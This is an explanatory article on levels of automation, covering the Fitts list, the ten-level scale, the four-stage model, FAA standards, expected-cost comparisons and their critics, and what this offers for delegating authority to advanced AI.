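# Levels of automation: setting machine authority function by function, and what this offers for delegating to advanced AI

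## The idea of levels of automation

A level of automation describes how much of a task a machine does and how much it leaves to a person. The idea comes from human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with equipment, and it developed around aircraft, air traffic control and remotely operated vehicles. *Automation*, a chapter of the design standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 2003, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a person used to do. Many arrangements lie between a person doing a whole job and a machine doing all of it. Researchers compare these arrangements by how well the work goes while the machine functions and how well people cope when it stops. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a short history of the field, lists levels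 of automation among its key subjects, along with adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes during the task.

An anaesthetist has to keep a patient's blood pressure within a safe range during an operation. Without automation, she would measure the pressure by hand, work out why it was falling, choose a remedy and inject it. If a manufacturer offered to automate blood pressure control, that could mean a monitor that sounds an alarm when the pressure drops, software that names the likely cause, a program that proposes a drug and a dose, or a pump that changes the dose on its own. A hospital might accept the alarm but refuse the self-adjusting pump. It might also accept the pump on condition that each change needs the anaesthetist's approval, and then somebody has to decide how long the pump waits for an answer and what it does if none comes. Whether to automate blood pressure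 control is therefore several questions, and a hospital can reasonably answer yes to some and no to others.

### Listing what people and machines do best

Engineers once approached the division of work between people and machines by comparing the abilities of each. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) planned a programme of psychological research for American air traffic control, and they wanted a general answer to which tasks people should do and which machines should do. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the report, and its list of 11 abilities is still called the Fitts list.

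The group judged that people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to general rules) and exercising judgment. It judged that machines were better at responding fast and with great force, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then wiping it, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once. Some of these judgments were based on measurements. For example, the human eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night. When experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them their instrument panel and told them to level the aircraft, the pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls. An automatic pilot would have reacted much sooner. Other judgments were little better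 than informed opinion, by the group's own account.

Read literally, the list means that each function should go to whichever side does it better. Designers could do little with this rule because one job can fall into both columns. A controller bringing aircraft in to land recognises a pattern on a radar screen, remembers for a minute what a pilot has just told him and calculates arrival times, and the list doesn't show how to divide that work. The machine column also went out of date, as Fitts and colleagues had expected when they wrote that they could not foresee what machines engineers would build. They gave inductive reasoning to people because nobody had yet made a machine that could do it, but machine-learning software now does it routinely. They also conceded that few rules existed for deciding when to build a machine for a given operation. In 1962 Fitts himself called the effort "trivial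 and somewhat misleading".

The biggest omission from the 11-line list that later designers remembered is what the handover does to the person, since the list compares a person and a machine only before it. The omission is odd because the group had discussed these effects a few pages earlier in the same chapter. They argued that people make poor monitors, that long inactivity leaves them bored, inattentive and sometimes asleep, and that a controller cannot take over sensibly in an emergency unless he has understood the traffic for some time beforehand. They also worried that a pilot who leaned on the autopilot would lose skill at flying by hand. The list also left out their proposal to reverse the usual arrangement and have machines monitor people. Equipment could, for example, make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired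 the committee behind the report, warned in his foreword that readers might dispute the point about monitoring.

The group also sketched four roles that people might have in a future control system. There might be no human operators. A person might watch an automatic system and step in when it broke down. A person might perform certain critical functions while semi-automatic machinery did the rest. Or people might keep making the decisions much as before, with better displays and computers to help them. These roles already form a coarse scale of automation, though the group used them only to show the range of possibilities.

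### Ten levels

A finer scale came from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. At the time, nobody could build a robot that could do an unfamiliar job on the seabed by itself, and steering an arm by hand from a distance was clumsy. Sheridan and Verplank focused on a middle option they called supervisory control, in which a computer acts on its own for short periods under restricted conditions while a person watches and sometimes intervenes.

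T. L. Brooks, then writing a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a system of this kind. One of its routines, which removed a nut from a bolt, shows how finely a job can be divided between a person and a machine. The operator placed the gripper on the nut and recorded the position. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance was above a set level, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, returned and turned it again. If the resistance was lower, the nut was free. The person had chosen the nut and the method, while the machine decided after each turn whether the nut was off.

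Sheridan and Verplank arranged such divisions of authority on a scale of ten levels. The table paraphrases the version the FAA prints, numbered from least to most automation.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | Choose and act |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose and act |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Follow it or ignore it, and act |
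| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Withhold approval |
| 6 | Acts after a set time unless the person objects | Veto before time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | Respond afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only when asked | Ask, then respond |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it judges a report necessary | Respond if told |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

The numbers rank the levels but don't measure the distance between them, and some steps matter far more than others. Going from level 2 to level 3 saves the person some reading. Going from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the person doesn't respond. Suppose the anaesthetist is busy clearing the patient's airway when the pump proposes a higher dose. At level 5 nothing happens until she answers, so a patient who needs the higher dose goes without it. At level 6 the dose goes up when the time runs out, even if the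 patient doesn't need it. Which mistake is worse depends on the drug and the patient, so the lower level is not always the more cautious choice.

At level 7 the operator can no longer prevent the machine's action and can only repair its effects. From level 8 upwards, she may not know that there is anything to repair. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA tells designers to go no higher than level 4, where the machine suggests a preferred option. It accepts high levels where uncertainty and risk are both small.

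The scale handles information badly because its levels describe options, approvals and actions. A monitor that filters out most of its readings and displays the three it rates most urgent has done a good deal of work for the anaesthetist, but it is hard to place at any of the ten levels.

### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by dividing the work into four functions, or stages. They proposed that designers set a level for each one separately, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The falling blood pressure example involves all four functions.

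Information acquisition means sensing and recording data and picking out what deserves attention. Here, a monitor reads the pressure continuously and raises an alert when it falls below a limit.

Information analysis is working out what the data mean, including what is likely to happen next. Software might combine blood pressure with heart rate and the drugs already given, and suggest that the patient is losing blood or that the anaesthetic has relaxed the blood vessels too far.

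Decision selection is choosing what to do about it. A program might recommend replacing the lost fluid or giving a particular dose of a drug that narrows the vessels. The ten levels fit this stage most naturally, since the program might list several treatments, recommend one or choose one without human approval.

Action implementation is carrying out the choice. An infusion pump, for example, pushes the drug into the vein at the set rate, which someone would otherwise have to do by hand.

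The first two stages together make up information automation, and the third is decision automation. An operating theatre can combine a high level at one stage with a low level at another, so it is not useful to ask whether the room as a whole is automated. A monitor that measures continuously and a pump that holds its rate for hours are both highly automatic, but the anaesthetist may still make the diagnosis and choose the treatment entirely by herself.

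Splitting the work also makes it easier to follow a mistake from one stage to the next. For example, a blocked line might make the pressure read falsely low. If only acquisition is automatic, the alarm sounds, and the anaesthetist looks at the patient, finds a strong pulse and checks the line. If software also makes the diagnosis, she has a false reading and a plausible explanation for it, and she may be slower to doubt either. If all four stages are automatic, the system gives the drug to a patient whose pressure was normal. The harm from the same sensor fault depends on how many of the later steps still involve a person.

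Parasuraman and colleagues also meant the four-stage model as a design method, in which designers first consider the effect of automation on human performance, then the machine's reliability and the consequences of its decisions.

### What happens to the person

Human performance comes first because, in their view, automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. A person who used to control a process now monitors the automation that controls it, and researchers have a few terms for what can go wrong.

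Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening in the system now and what will happen next. The 1951 group described the idea without naming it when they wrote about the controller's grasp of the traffic picture. People who only watch a machine tend to lose this knowledge and fall "out of the loop", which makes them slow to notice that the machine has failed and slow to put things right. If a pump has managed a patient's blood pressure for three hours and then fails, the anaesthetist has to find out how much drug has gone in and why before she can safely do anything. The FAA requires that users have an active role at every level of automation, on the ground that nobody stays aware of a system's state passively.

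Endsley and Kaber (1999) explain in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that designers had traditionally assigned each task to either the person or the machine, and that intermediate levels were appealing because they might keep the person involved enough to stay aware and recover from failures.

Complacency is checking a machine too little because it is usually right. It is hard to cure because a better machine gives people more reason to be complacent. Automation bias is the related habit of using the machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking at the evidence. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine failed to flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's advice without checking it or even against contrary evidence. For example, an anaesthetist makes an error of commission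 if she treats a falsely low blood pressure reading despite feeling a strong pulse. People can also lose skill, so researchers measure return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do a task after the automation that did it has failed.

To compare whole systems on these effects when they differ in both stage and level, researchers rank them by degree of automation, which is greater at higher levels and later stages. Software that names one diagnosis ranks above software that lists five, and a program that recommends a treatment ranks above one that stops at the diagnosis. The ranking is unclear when one system has the higher level and the other works at the later stage, as when one fully automates diagnosis and the other leaves diagnosis to a person but then lists treatments. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends a model based on degree of automation,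 in which designers weigh the help automation gives in routine work against the harm when it fails. He grants that the model needs both simplifying and elaborating to be useful to them.

### The question for advanced AI

Most of the machines in this history did one job. A blood pressure monitor cannot choose a drug, so its makers never had to decide whether to let it. A general-purpose AI system can read the patient's record, name a likely cause, propose a treatment and, if someone connects it to the pump, send the order. In an office, one system can collect the invoices, spot an unusual one, decide to withhold payment and write to the supplier. Once a single system can attempt all four stages, people have to decide how to divide the work, because the system's technical limits no longer determine it.

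People who hand over authority function by function need to know which functions should come first, at what level, and on what evidence. The four-stage model helps pose these questions for each function. Whether it also helps answer them depends partly on how well findings about pilots, controllers and plant operators, who mostly worked with single-purpose machines, apply to systems that attempt almost anything. It also depends on how far good results at one stage are evidence about another. A hospital that has let an AI system read its monitors for a year has learned how well the system reads monitors, but may have learned very little about how well it would set doses.

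## How the four-stage model chooses a level for each function

A hospital that accepts a blood pressure alarm but refuses a self-adjusting pump has set different levels of automation for different stages. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a procedure for making such choices deliberately, and wrote that their model gave designers "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far. Designers take one function at a time, propose a level for it, and check the proposal first against its effects on people and then against reliability and the consequences of error.

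### From a function to a level

Suppose a manufacturer is planning software to help anaesthetists treat falling blood pressure. The designers first assign each feature to a stage. Naming the likely cause is information analysis and proposing a drug is decision selection, so a product that does both needs a level of automation for each. For the choice of drug, they might start at level 6 on the ten-level scale, where a pump gives the proposed dose after, say, 30 seconds unless the anaesthetist objects.

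Next the designers consider how level 6 would change the anaesthetist's work. Her mental workload should fall because she no longer has to start each dose, but it may rise if she has to read and judge a proposal every few minutes. The FAA warns that badly designed cockpit automation can add work during take-off and landing, when pilots are already busy, and reduce it during cruise, when they have little to do. The designers also ask whether the anaesthetist will still know how much drug the patient has had (situation awareness), whether she will keep checking the doses after several hundred sensible ones (complacency), and whether a trainee who has always used the pump could manage without it (skill loss).

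Any of these effects can lead the designers to change the level. If anaesthetists in a simulator seldom objected within 30 seconds, even to a wrong dose, the designers could try level 5, where the pump acts only with approval, and run the trial again. If approving every dose then distracted people from the patient, the designers might let the pump make small changes by itself and ask about large ones. They repeat this until they find a level, or a range of levels, at which people work well. Then they consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be, which may rule out some of the range and send them back to the start.

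The order in which designers apply the criteria matters when the criteria conflict. A pump that picks the right dose 99.5% of the time looks like a good candidate for full automation if designers consider reliability first. If they consider the anaesthetist first, they have to ask what she will do in the other 0.5% of cases, after hours with little reason to watch. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore make human performance the primary criterion and the consequences of error a secondary one. A dangerous enough error can still require a lower level of automation, even if people handled the higher one comfortably.

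The procedure produces an upper bound on the level of automation, and the model gives no reason to automate that far. A hospital may stay below the bound because its staff are new to the pump or because the pump isn't worth its price.

Parasuraman and colleagues give no weights for the criteria. If a higher level cuts the anaesthetist's workload by a third but makes her ten seconds slower to notice a fault, designers cannot use the procedure to decide whether the trade is worthwhile. Two careful teams could follow every step and choose different levels. "An objective basis" is therefore too strong a description. The procedure fixes which questions designers ask and in what order, but they still answer many of them by judgment.

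### Reliability and the cost of error

An unreliable machine makes more mistakes, and people who have seen those mistakes may stop using it and lose the help it could have given. Designers therefore need a figure for reliability, which is harder to get than it seems.

In *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a National Research Council panel advising the FAA described how engineers usually produce reliability figures. In a fault tree, the engineer starts from the failure of some function, such as radar, and works backwards to its possible causes. Radar fails if the antennas, the computers that process the signals, the displays or the controller's attention fail. The computers fail only if the main machine and its backup both fail. The engineer puts a probability on each event and calculates the reliability of the whole, for example 0.997.

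The panel urged "extreme caution" with numbers like that. The figure is an estimate of an average, and its uncertainty is very large when failures are rare. Engineers also cannot include failures they have not imagined. The panel doubted that any analyst would have predicted a construction worker with a mechanical digger cutting the power to New York's radar approach control centre. Software and human operators, two of the most important parts of any future system, are also extremely hard to put a number on. These weaknesses matter most for the rare, serious failures that should keep the level of automation low.

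The other secondary criterion is the harm a wrong decision could do, which designers combine with its probability to get the risk. The panel compared two decisions by the same controller. Automatically handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable consequences and low risk. Automatically sending the aircraft an instruction to change course or height has a less certain outcome, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow the instruction incorrectly. The panel concluded that the second task should have a lower limit on automation, even though a computer could send both messages equally well.

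### The resulting rules

From these criteria Parasuraman and colleagues derived recommendations for each stage. The table gives them as upper bounds.

| Stage and situation | Upper bound | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition and analysis | High | The machine is reliable |
| Decision selection, low risk | High | None beyond the usual checks on human performance |
| Decision selection, high risk, and a person may have to take over | One suggested option | The person chooses |
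| Decision selection, no time for a person to respond | High | The person really could not act in time |
| Decision selection, nobody expected to intervene | Full | The machine can handle unforeseen faults |
| Action implementation, after a high-risk decision that the machine has largely made | Moderate | A person keeps some part of the action |

The information stages get a high bound because the machine's output affects the patient only through a person. The ten-level scale does little to define a high level for these stages. The National Research Council panel, whose scheme treated acquisition and analysis as a single dimension, listed six things that software can do with raw data: filter it, send different items to different people, combine or convert it, state how confident it is in the data, check one sensor against another, and respond to requests in ordinary language. For example,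 software might use the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to calculate a priority score based on how soon they will meet. The more of these things a system does, and the better it does them, the higher its level. A monitor that displays only its three most urgent readings would therefore rank high on filtering, though hiding the other readings can also influence the person's decision.

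Low-risk decisions also get a high bound, since even frequent mistakes do little harm. High-risk decisions get a low one because an anaesthetist who has only watched a pump choose the treatments is not ready to take over when it fails. The low bound therefore serves no purpose if she could not take over even after choosing the treatments herself.

Under the exception for time, a machine may act alone if the damage would be done before anyone could respond, as in the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor. But people respond at different speeds, so the designer has to choose whose response time to plan for. If an emergency leaves eight seconds to act, a designer who plans for the typical pilot, who needs five seconds, will leave the decision with the crew, while one who plans for the slowest, who needs fifteen, will automate it. The National Research Council panel warned policy makers that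 typical and worst-case response times can have very different implications, and asked analysts to justify the one they used.

The other exception allows full automation when designers expect nobody to intervene, provided the machine can handle faults they did not foresee. It is very hard to show that a machine meets this condition, because designers can't test for such faults. They can instead point to a long record of operation, or to a design in which every failure leads to a safe stop, as when a lift halts between floors. The pump that controls a patient's blood pressure has no safe stop, because the pressure may fall further if the pump switches itself off. The hospital therefore still needs somebody who can take over, and the limit on high-risk decisions still applies.

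### A human step at the end

Parasuraman and colleagues recommend limiting the level of action automation when a machine has done most of the work in reaching a risky decision, because the action is the last opportunity to notice that the decision was wrong. They recommend this even though a machine can usually carry out a chosen dose or change of course faster than a person and without slips of the hand. Keeping a deliberate human step at the action stage is called error trapping.

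Suppose an air traffic controller's software proposes that an aircraft descend to 8,000 feet. If one keystroke sends the instruction, she can approve it without reading it, but if she has to speak it to the pilot over the radio, she must at least read the altitude, and she may remember that another aircraft is at 8,000 feet. The National Research Council panel recommended manual or spoken action when a machine narrows the choice to a few options, and particularly when it suggests only one, because this would encourage the controller to review the machine's recommendation. So at these levels, the case for leaving the action to a person gets stronger as the machine contributes more to the decision.

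The panel applied the same principle in the cockpit. Controllers can send instructions to an aircraft as digital messages, and a system could load these straight into the flight management computer, which guides the aircraft along its route. The panel recommended that any message affecting control of the aircraft be loaded only when the pilot chooses to load it. They worried that with automatic loading, computers on the ground and in the air might in effect control the flight while pilots lost track of what the messages contained.

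Keeping a manual step to trap errors has drawbacks. Speaking an instruction takes longer than pressing a key, and the controller may misspeak. Someone who confirms hundreds of instructions a day may also come to do it without thinking. Such a step can also conflict with the FAA standard, which recommends automating a well-practised sequence of actions completely or leaving it completely manual, because automating part of one gives no advantage and may make performance worse. To catch errors, a manual step has to require some thought about the decision, and this becomes harder to ensure the longer people do it.

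The panel's recommendations for air traffic control came close to those Parasuraman and colleagues published two years later. The panel wanted reliable, high-level automation of information, high levels of decision automation for tasks with little uncertainty or risk, and automation that only suggested decisions for the rest. Designers who went further with a risky task would have to guard against loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, and show that controllers could recover from a failure and resolve the conflict if two aircraft came too close. The agreement is not independent support for the model, because Wickens and Parasuraman were two of the editors of the panel's report.

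### What the FAA adopted

The FAA's 2003 standard adopted the panel's limit on risky decisions almost word for word, citing the National Research Council, but made it a recommendation ("should") rather than a requirement ("shall"). The FAA did require designers to follow an older principle from the aviation researcher Charles Billings, which allows them to automate a function only if doing so improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or human performance. Taken literally, this is stricter than the four-stage model, since almost any automation reduces human involvement. The FAA also recommended that people be able to override automation unless they would have too little time to decide, which is a version of the exception for time.

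Ahlstrom (2016) updated the whole *Human Factors Design Standard* for use across the FAA and stressed that applying it takes expert judgment. Her edition keeps the limit on risky decisions as a recommendation. The FAA's page for the standard lists this edition as the reference.

The limit may not last. Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021), in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*, drafted a replacement for the automation chapter at the Department of Transportation's Volpe Center. They kept the ten-level table but left out the limit, and they softened the requirement about human involvement into advice to automate only where this improves performance by supporting users' tasks. The draft still includes guidance that decision aids should assist people and not replace them. These changes don't mean that the FAA now favours automation for its own sake. Head (2025)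 reported in The Air Current, an aviation news service, that the agency was preparing a framework for approving highly automated aircraft and did not assume that automation is always safer.

Cardosi and colleagues also wrote that decision aids should offer a recommendation if it is at least 70% reliable. The four-stage model sets no such threshold. The research they cite found that alerts with at least 70–75% accuracy were more useful than no alerts, particularly when people were busy. But an alert about a likely event is information automation, so this is weak evidence for a rule about recommending decisions. One threshold also can't suit every decision. A suggestion that is wrong three times in ten may be welcome if a mistake wastes a minute, but few anaesthetists would want one about a drug dose.

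### Putting numbers on the choice

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compared the expected value, or average result over many cases, of having a person or a machine detect failures. This method explicitly accounts for the harm mistakes cause. The calculation needs the rates at which each one misses real failures and raises false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions and benefit from right ones, and how often failures occur.

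Let *p* be the probability of a failure, *m* and *f* the person's rates of misses and false alarms, and *n* and *g* the machine's. Let *M* be what it costs to miss a failure compared with catching it, and *F* what it costs to raise a false alarm compared with correctly doing nothing. The machine is the better choice if

*p* × (*m* − *n*) × *M* + (1 − *p*) × (*f* − *g*) × *F* > 0

The first part is what the machine saves by missing fewer failures. The second is what it saves, or loses, on false alarms.

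An invented case shows why the frequency of failures matters. A blocked line can make a patient's blood pressure read falsely low, and either the anaesthetist or a program could check for such faults. The anaesthetist misses 20% of them and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. The program misses only 2% but raises a false alarm in 1% of checks. A missed fault counts as 10,000 units of harm and a false alarm as 100. If one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, the average harm per check is about 2.1 for her and 1.2 for the program, so the program should do the job. If the rate is one in 10,000, the average is about 0.3 for her and 1.0 for the program, because nearly all of the program's alarms are false. The two are equal when roughly one check in 2,000 involves a fault.

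Sheridan and Parasuraman noted that the method can also compare different modes of automation, so it can be used to choose between levels. In another invented example, an office AI system decides which supplier invoices to pay and gets 1% of them wrong. The company can have the system suggest a decision to a clerk, let it pay after a delay unless the clerk objects, or let it pay without asking. Clerks catch 60% of the errors when they make the decision themselves, 20% when they can only veto, and none under full automation. Their time costs 20 per invoice when they decide, 5 when they can only veto, and nothing under full automation.

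The expected cost per invoice is the error rate times the share of errors the clerk misses times the cost of an error, plus the cost of the clerk's time. If an error costs 10,000, the expected cost with a suggestion is 0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 + 20 = 60.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Cost of review | Expected cost if an error costs 10,000 | Expected cost if an error costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
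| System suggests, clerk decides | 60% | 20 | 60 | 24 |
| System pays unless clerk objects | 20% | 5 | 85 | 13 |
| System pays without asking | 0% | 0 | 100 | 10 |

When errors do a lot of harm, the lowest level of automation has the smallest combined total of checking effort and harm, and the ranking of the levels reverses when errors do little harm. The veto is best when the harm is between 2,500 and 3,750 per error. This agrees with the rules of the four-stage model, in which designers allow less automation of decisions as the risk rises. Unlike those rules, the calculation puts checking effort and harm from errors in the same units, so designers can weigh one against the other.

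These results depend on the catch rate, though. Suppose that an error costs 10,000 and that clerks who get a suggestion catch 35% of errors instead of the 60% in the table. The suggestion then costs 85, no better than the veto. At 20% it costs 100, the same as having no clerk, and below that the check costs more than it saves. The company can't determine its clerks' catch rate from the software's specification.

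The human criteria from the first part of the procedure enter this calculation through the catch rate. A clerk catches fewer errors after being given too many invoices, ceasing to expect mistakes, or forgetting how to judge an invoice unaided. If the system's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the catch rate will probably fall too. Even if the clerk still caught 60% of errors, full automation would then have the lowest expected cost, at 10 compared with 24 for the suggestion.

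Clerks can also do harm by overruling the system when it is right. If a clerk who receives suggestions changes 0.5% of the correct decisions to wrong ones, and each mistake also costs 10,000, the expected cost of using suggestions rises from 60 to about 110. Full automation is then cheaper, even though the clerk still catches 60% of the system's errors. A trial that counts only the errors people catch will make human review look better than it is.

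Minimising the average cost may be the wrong goal when a single error could be catastrophic, and Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss other criteria. A hospital might reasonably accept a higher average cost to avoid a small chance of a death.

Designers can make some progress without an exact catch rate. The National Research Council panel described a nuclear safety study by Hall and colleagues (1981), who did not know the true rates of human error at a plant. They repeated the analysis with different assumed rates to find where human error made a big difference. The invoice company could do the same. With errors at 10,000, and ignoring wrongful overruling, it needs to know only whether its clerks catch more than 35% of them. A rate of 50% or 70% would lead to the same choice.

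To find out, the company could plant false invoices and count how many the clerks stop, but clerks who know about the test will probably look harder than usual. The panel saw this problem in simulator studies of emergencies, where operators know that something improbable could happen. It asked for research on how to extrapolate from their response times to ordinary work, where hardly anyone expects a failure.

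## Objections to splitting work into stages and levels

Designers who follow the four-stage model divide a job into functions, choose a level of automation for each, and expect the functions to work together when recombined. Critics have objected to every step. Some objections apply only to the ten-level scale, while others, if correct, would undermine the whole method.

### Automation changes the work that is left

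Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, rejected all methods that divide existing tasks between people and machines, including lists like the one by Fitts and colleagues. Researchers had nicknamed these lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods argued that automating a function always changes the rest of a person's work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, whereas designers who use these lists assume that the rest of the job stays the same. They thought designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together". Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already warned that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operator, whom designers usually leave responsible for abnormal conditions.

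Suppose an anaesthetist gives 20 doses of a drug during a long operation and spends 30 seconds choosing and injecting each one. If designers hand this function to a pump that proposes 60 smaller adjustments, and she takes ten seconds to read each, she still spends ten minutes on it, though the designers might have expected to save her that time. Her work also changes, because she now has to guess why the pump proposed a change before its timer runs out, and remember which changes she has let through.

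Dekker and Woods had seen something similar when they tested a plan for American air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999). Under this plan, pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. Dekker and Woods gathered four working controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher around a mock radar display and gave them invented pages from future handbooks. They then presented an incident in which two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio, and probably its altitude reporting, just after its pilot had reported starting a climb.

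One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft at once, and another replied that this would be "a mad scramble". Taking control of only the nearest few might push them into the path of those behind. If every pilot had to announce each manoeuvre, the controller would get too many messages to handle. A general warning would help little because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The group did not agree on any of these options, and eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

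Dekker and Woods concluded that the plan put controllers in a double bind. If they stepped in early, they would have little evidence to justify it and too many aircraft to handle. If they waited for evidence, they would take over a worsening situation with few options left. A computer alarm wouldn't help much, since its designers would tend to set it off either too early or too late. The hard part of the job became judging whether the pilots were coping, and the ten-level list doesn't show when a supervisor should step in.

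This exploratory study had six participants, used still pictures, set no hard time limit and made no comparison with the existing system. It is good evidence that a new and difficult task can appear when a machine or another person takes over an old one, but a poor basis for estimating how often controllers would fail at that task. Dekker and Woods nevertheless believed that training could not remove the dilemma.

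Parasuraman and colleagues start from much the same premise, and their procedure partly accounts for the changed work because designers check human performance first. But designers begin with a list of the functions in the job, and nobody would have included "judge whether the pilots are coping" in a list drawn from the old job. They would have to notice the new task during a trial, add it to the list and start again, which the model allows but does not require. The objection therefore succeeds against designers who divide up the work once on paper, but is much weaker against those who run realistic trials and revise the list.

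In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens called the "abracadabra" description a caricature and alleged several factual and conceptual errors in it. They gave more space to a wider charge, made by Dekker and Erik Hollnagel in 2004, that situation awareness, mental workload and trust are "folk models" with no scientific standing. Designers use these concepts to compare levels of automation, so if the charge were right, the primary criterion of the four-stage model would mean almost nothing. Parasuraman and colleagues answered that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from performance.

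*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, a paper on measurement, takes a reasonable middle position, arguing that terms like workload get most of their meaning from the procedures used to measure them. On that view, designers can use a workload score to compare two pumps without first deciding what workload is.

### Two pumps at the same level

Other critics think that choosing a level leaves out most of what makes a person and a machine work well together. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues observed that nearly every approach to human-machine cooperation relied on levels of autonomy to assign tasks. They proposed coactive design, in which designers begin with interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other to do its part.

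Suppose two pumps both work at level 5, where the machine acts only if the person approves. One displays a proposed dose and the words "yes" and "no". The other also displays the readings behind the proposal, the total drug given so far and the dose it will probably propose next. The anaesthetist can also tell this second pump to give less, or to wait because the surgeon is about to release a clamp. The pumps are equally automated, but she would find it far easier to catch a mistake with the second.

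To design the second pump, a team would go through the task step by step and ask who can do each step, who could help, and what the helper would need. One step is spotting a false reading from a blocked line. The anaesthetist can help because she can feel the patient's pulse, which the pump cannot do. She needs a label showing which sensor the pump is relying on and a button that makes it ignore that sensor. Choosing level 5 would not have told the team to include either.

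Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, reviewed coactive design alongside the levels, which he had helped to develop. He noted that coactive design needs a planned workflow and data on what each party can do. Designers seldom have these at the start of a project, so he suggested using levels for the first rough division of work and coactive design later, for the details and prototype tests.

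This is a sensible answer to the charge that levels leave too much out, since a first sketch always does, but it is less convincing if the sketch rules out good designs. Kaber's summary of the 2018 debate includes an objection by Neelam Naikar, a researcher on work organisation, that levels describe who does a task and not who could do it. A hospital may want both the anaesthetist and the pump to be able to set a dose, so that either can take over when the other has a problem. If a team assigns the function to one of them at the start, it may never build what the other would need to do it.

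### Automation and control on separate axes

On the ten-level scale, every gain in automation takes some control from the person. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks this trade is often unnecessary. A phone camera, for example, combines a lot of automation with a lot of human control. The software focuses, adjusts for the light and compensates for shaking hands. The person sees the picture before taking it, frames it, chooses the moment, and can touch the screen if the camera has focused on the wrong thing.

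In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) therefore put automation on one axis and human control on another. He illustrated the four combinations with devices that give pain relief after surgery.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, within fixed limits | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software uses sensor data to choose a safe dose |
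| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount | A machine chooses doses from the time of day, activity and sensor data |

Better software may not solve the problem with the machine in the bottom right, because its sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. The patient knows this, and the trigger is a way to use that information.

Shneiderman allows exceptions to his goal of combining high human control with high automation. He accepts full computer control of airbags and pacemakers, which must act too fast for anyone to intervene. Parasuraman and colleagues make a similar exception where people have no time to respond. Shneiderman also leaves some activities, such as playing the piano, mostly to people because they enjoy mastering them.

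Shneiderman's criticism is right about the single scale but wrong about the four-stage model. Designers can describe the camera with that model by giving focusing a high level and the choice of subject a low one. He wrote that the stages still imply that full automation is the goal, but the model sets only upper bounds on automation. His own scheme is also imprecise, because he leaves objective measures of control and automation to future work. Two designers could therefore put the same pump in different boxes, and a veto that the anaesthetist never has time to use might count as a great deal of control.

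However, the devices in the top row expose a gap in the ten levels. To prevent overdoses, the simpler device locks its trigger for six to ten minutes after each dose and limits the total over a few hours. The patient decides and the machine sometimes refuses. None of the ten levels describes a machine vetoing a person, although level 6 covers the reverse. Locks like this one are common. On some aircraft, for example, pilots cannot engage reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues proposed machines that check people, so it is strange that the scale leaves the idea out.

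Shneiderman also disagrees with the advocates of coactive design. He insists that computers are not teammates or "co-active partners", and worries that calling them partners blurs human responsibility. The disagreement is partly about words, since his camera and the second pump both let the user see what the machine is about to do and correct it.

### Do the levels predict performance?

Criteria for choosing levels are useful only if designers can predict how people will perform at each level. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on this question. In the opening paper, Kaber admitted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results. He wanted researchers to define levels in more detail and state their expected effects on performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong.

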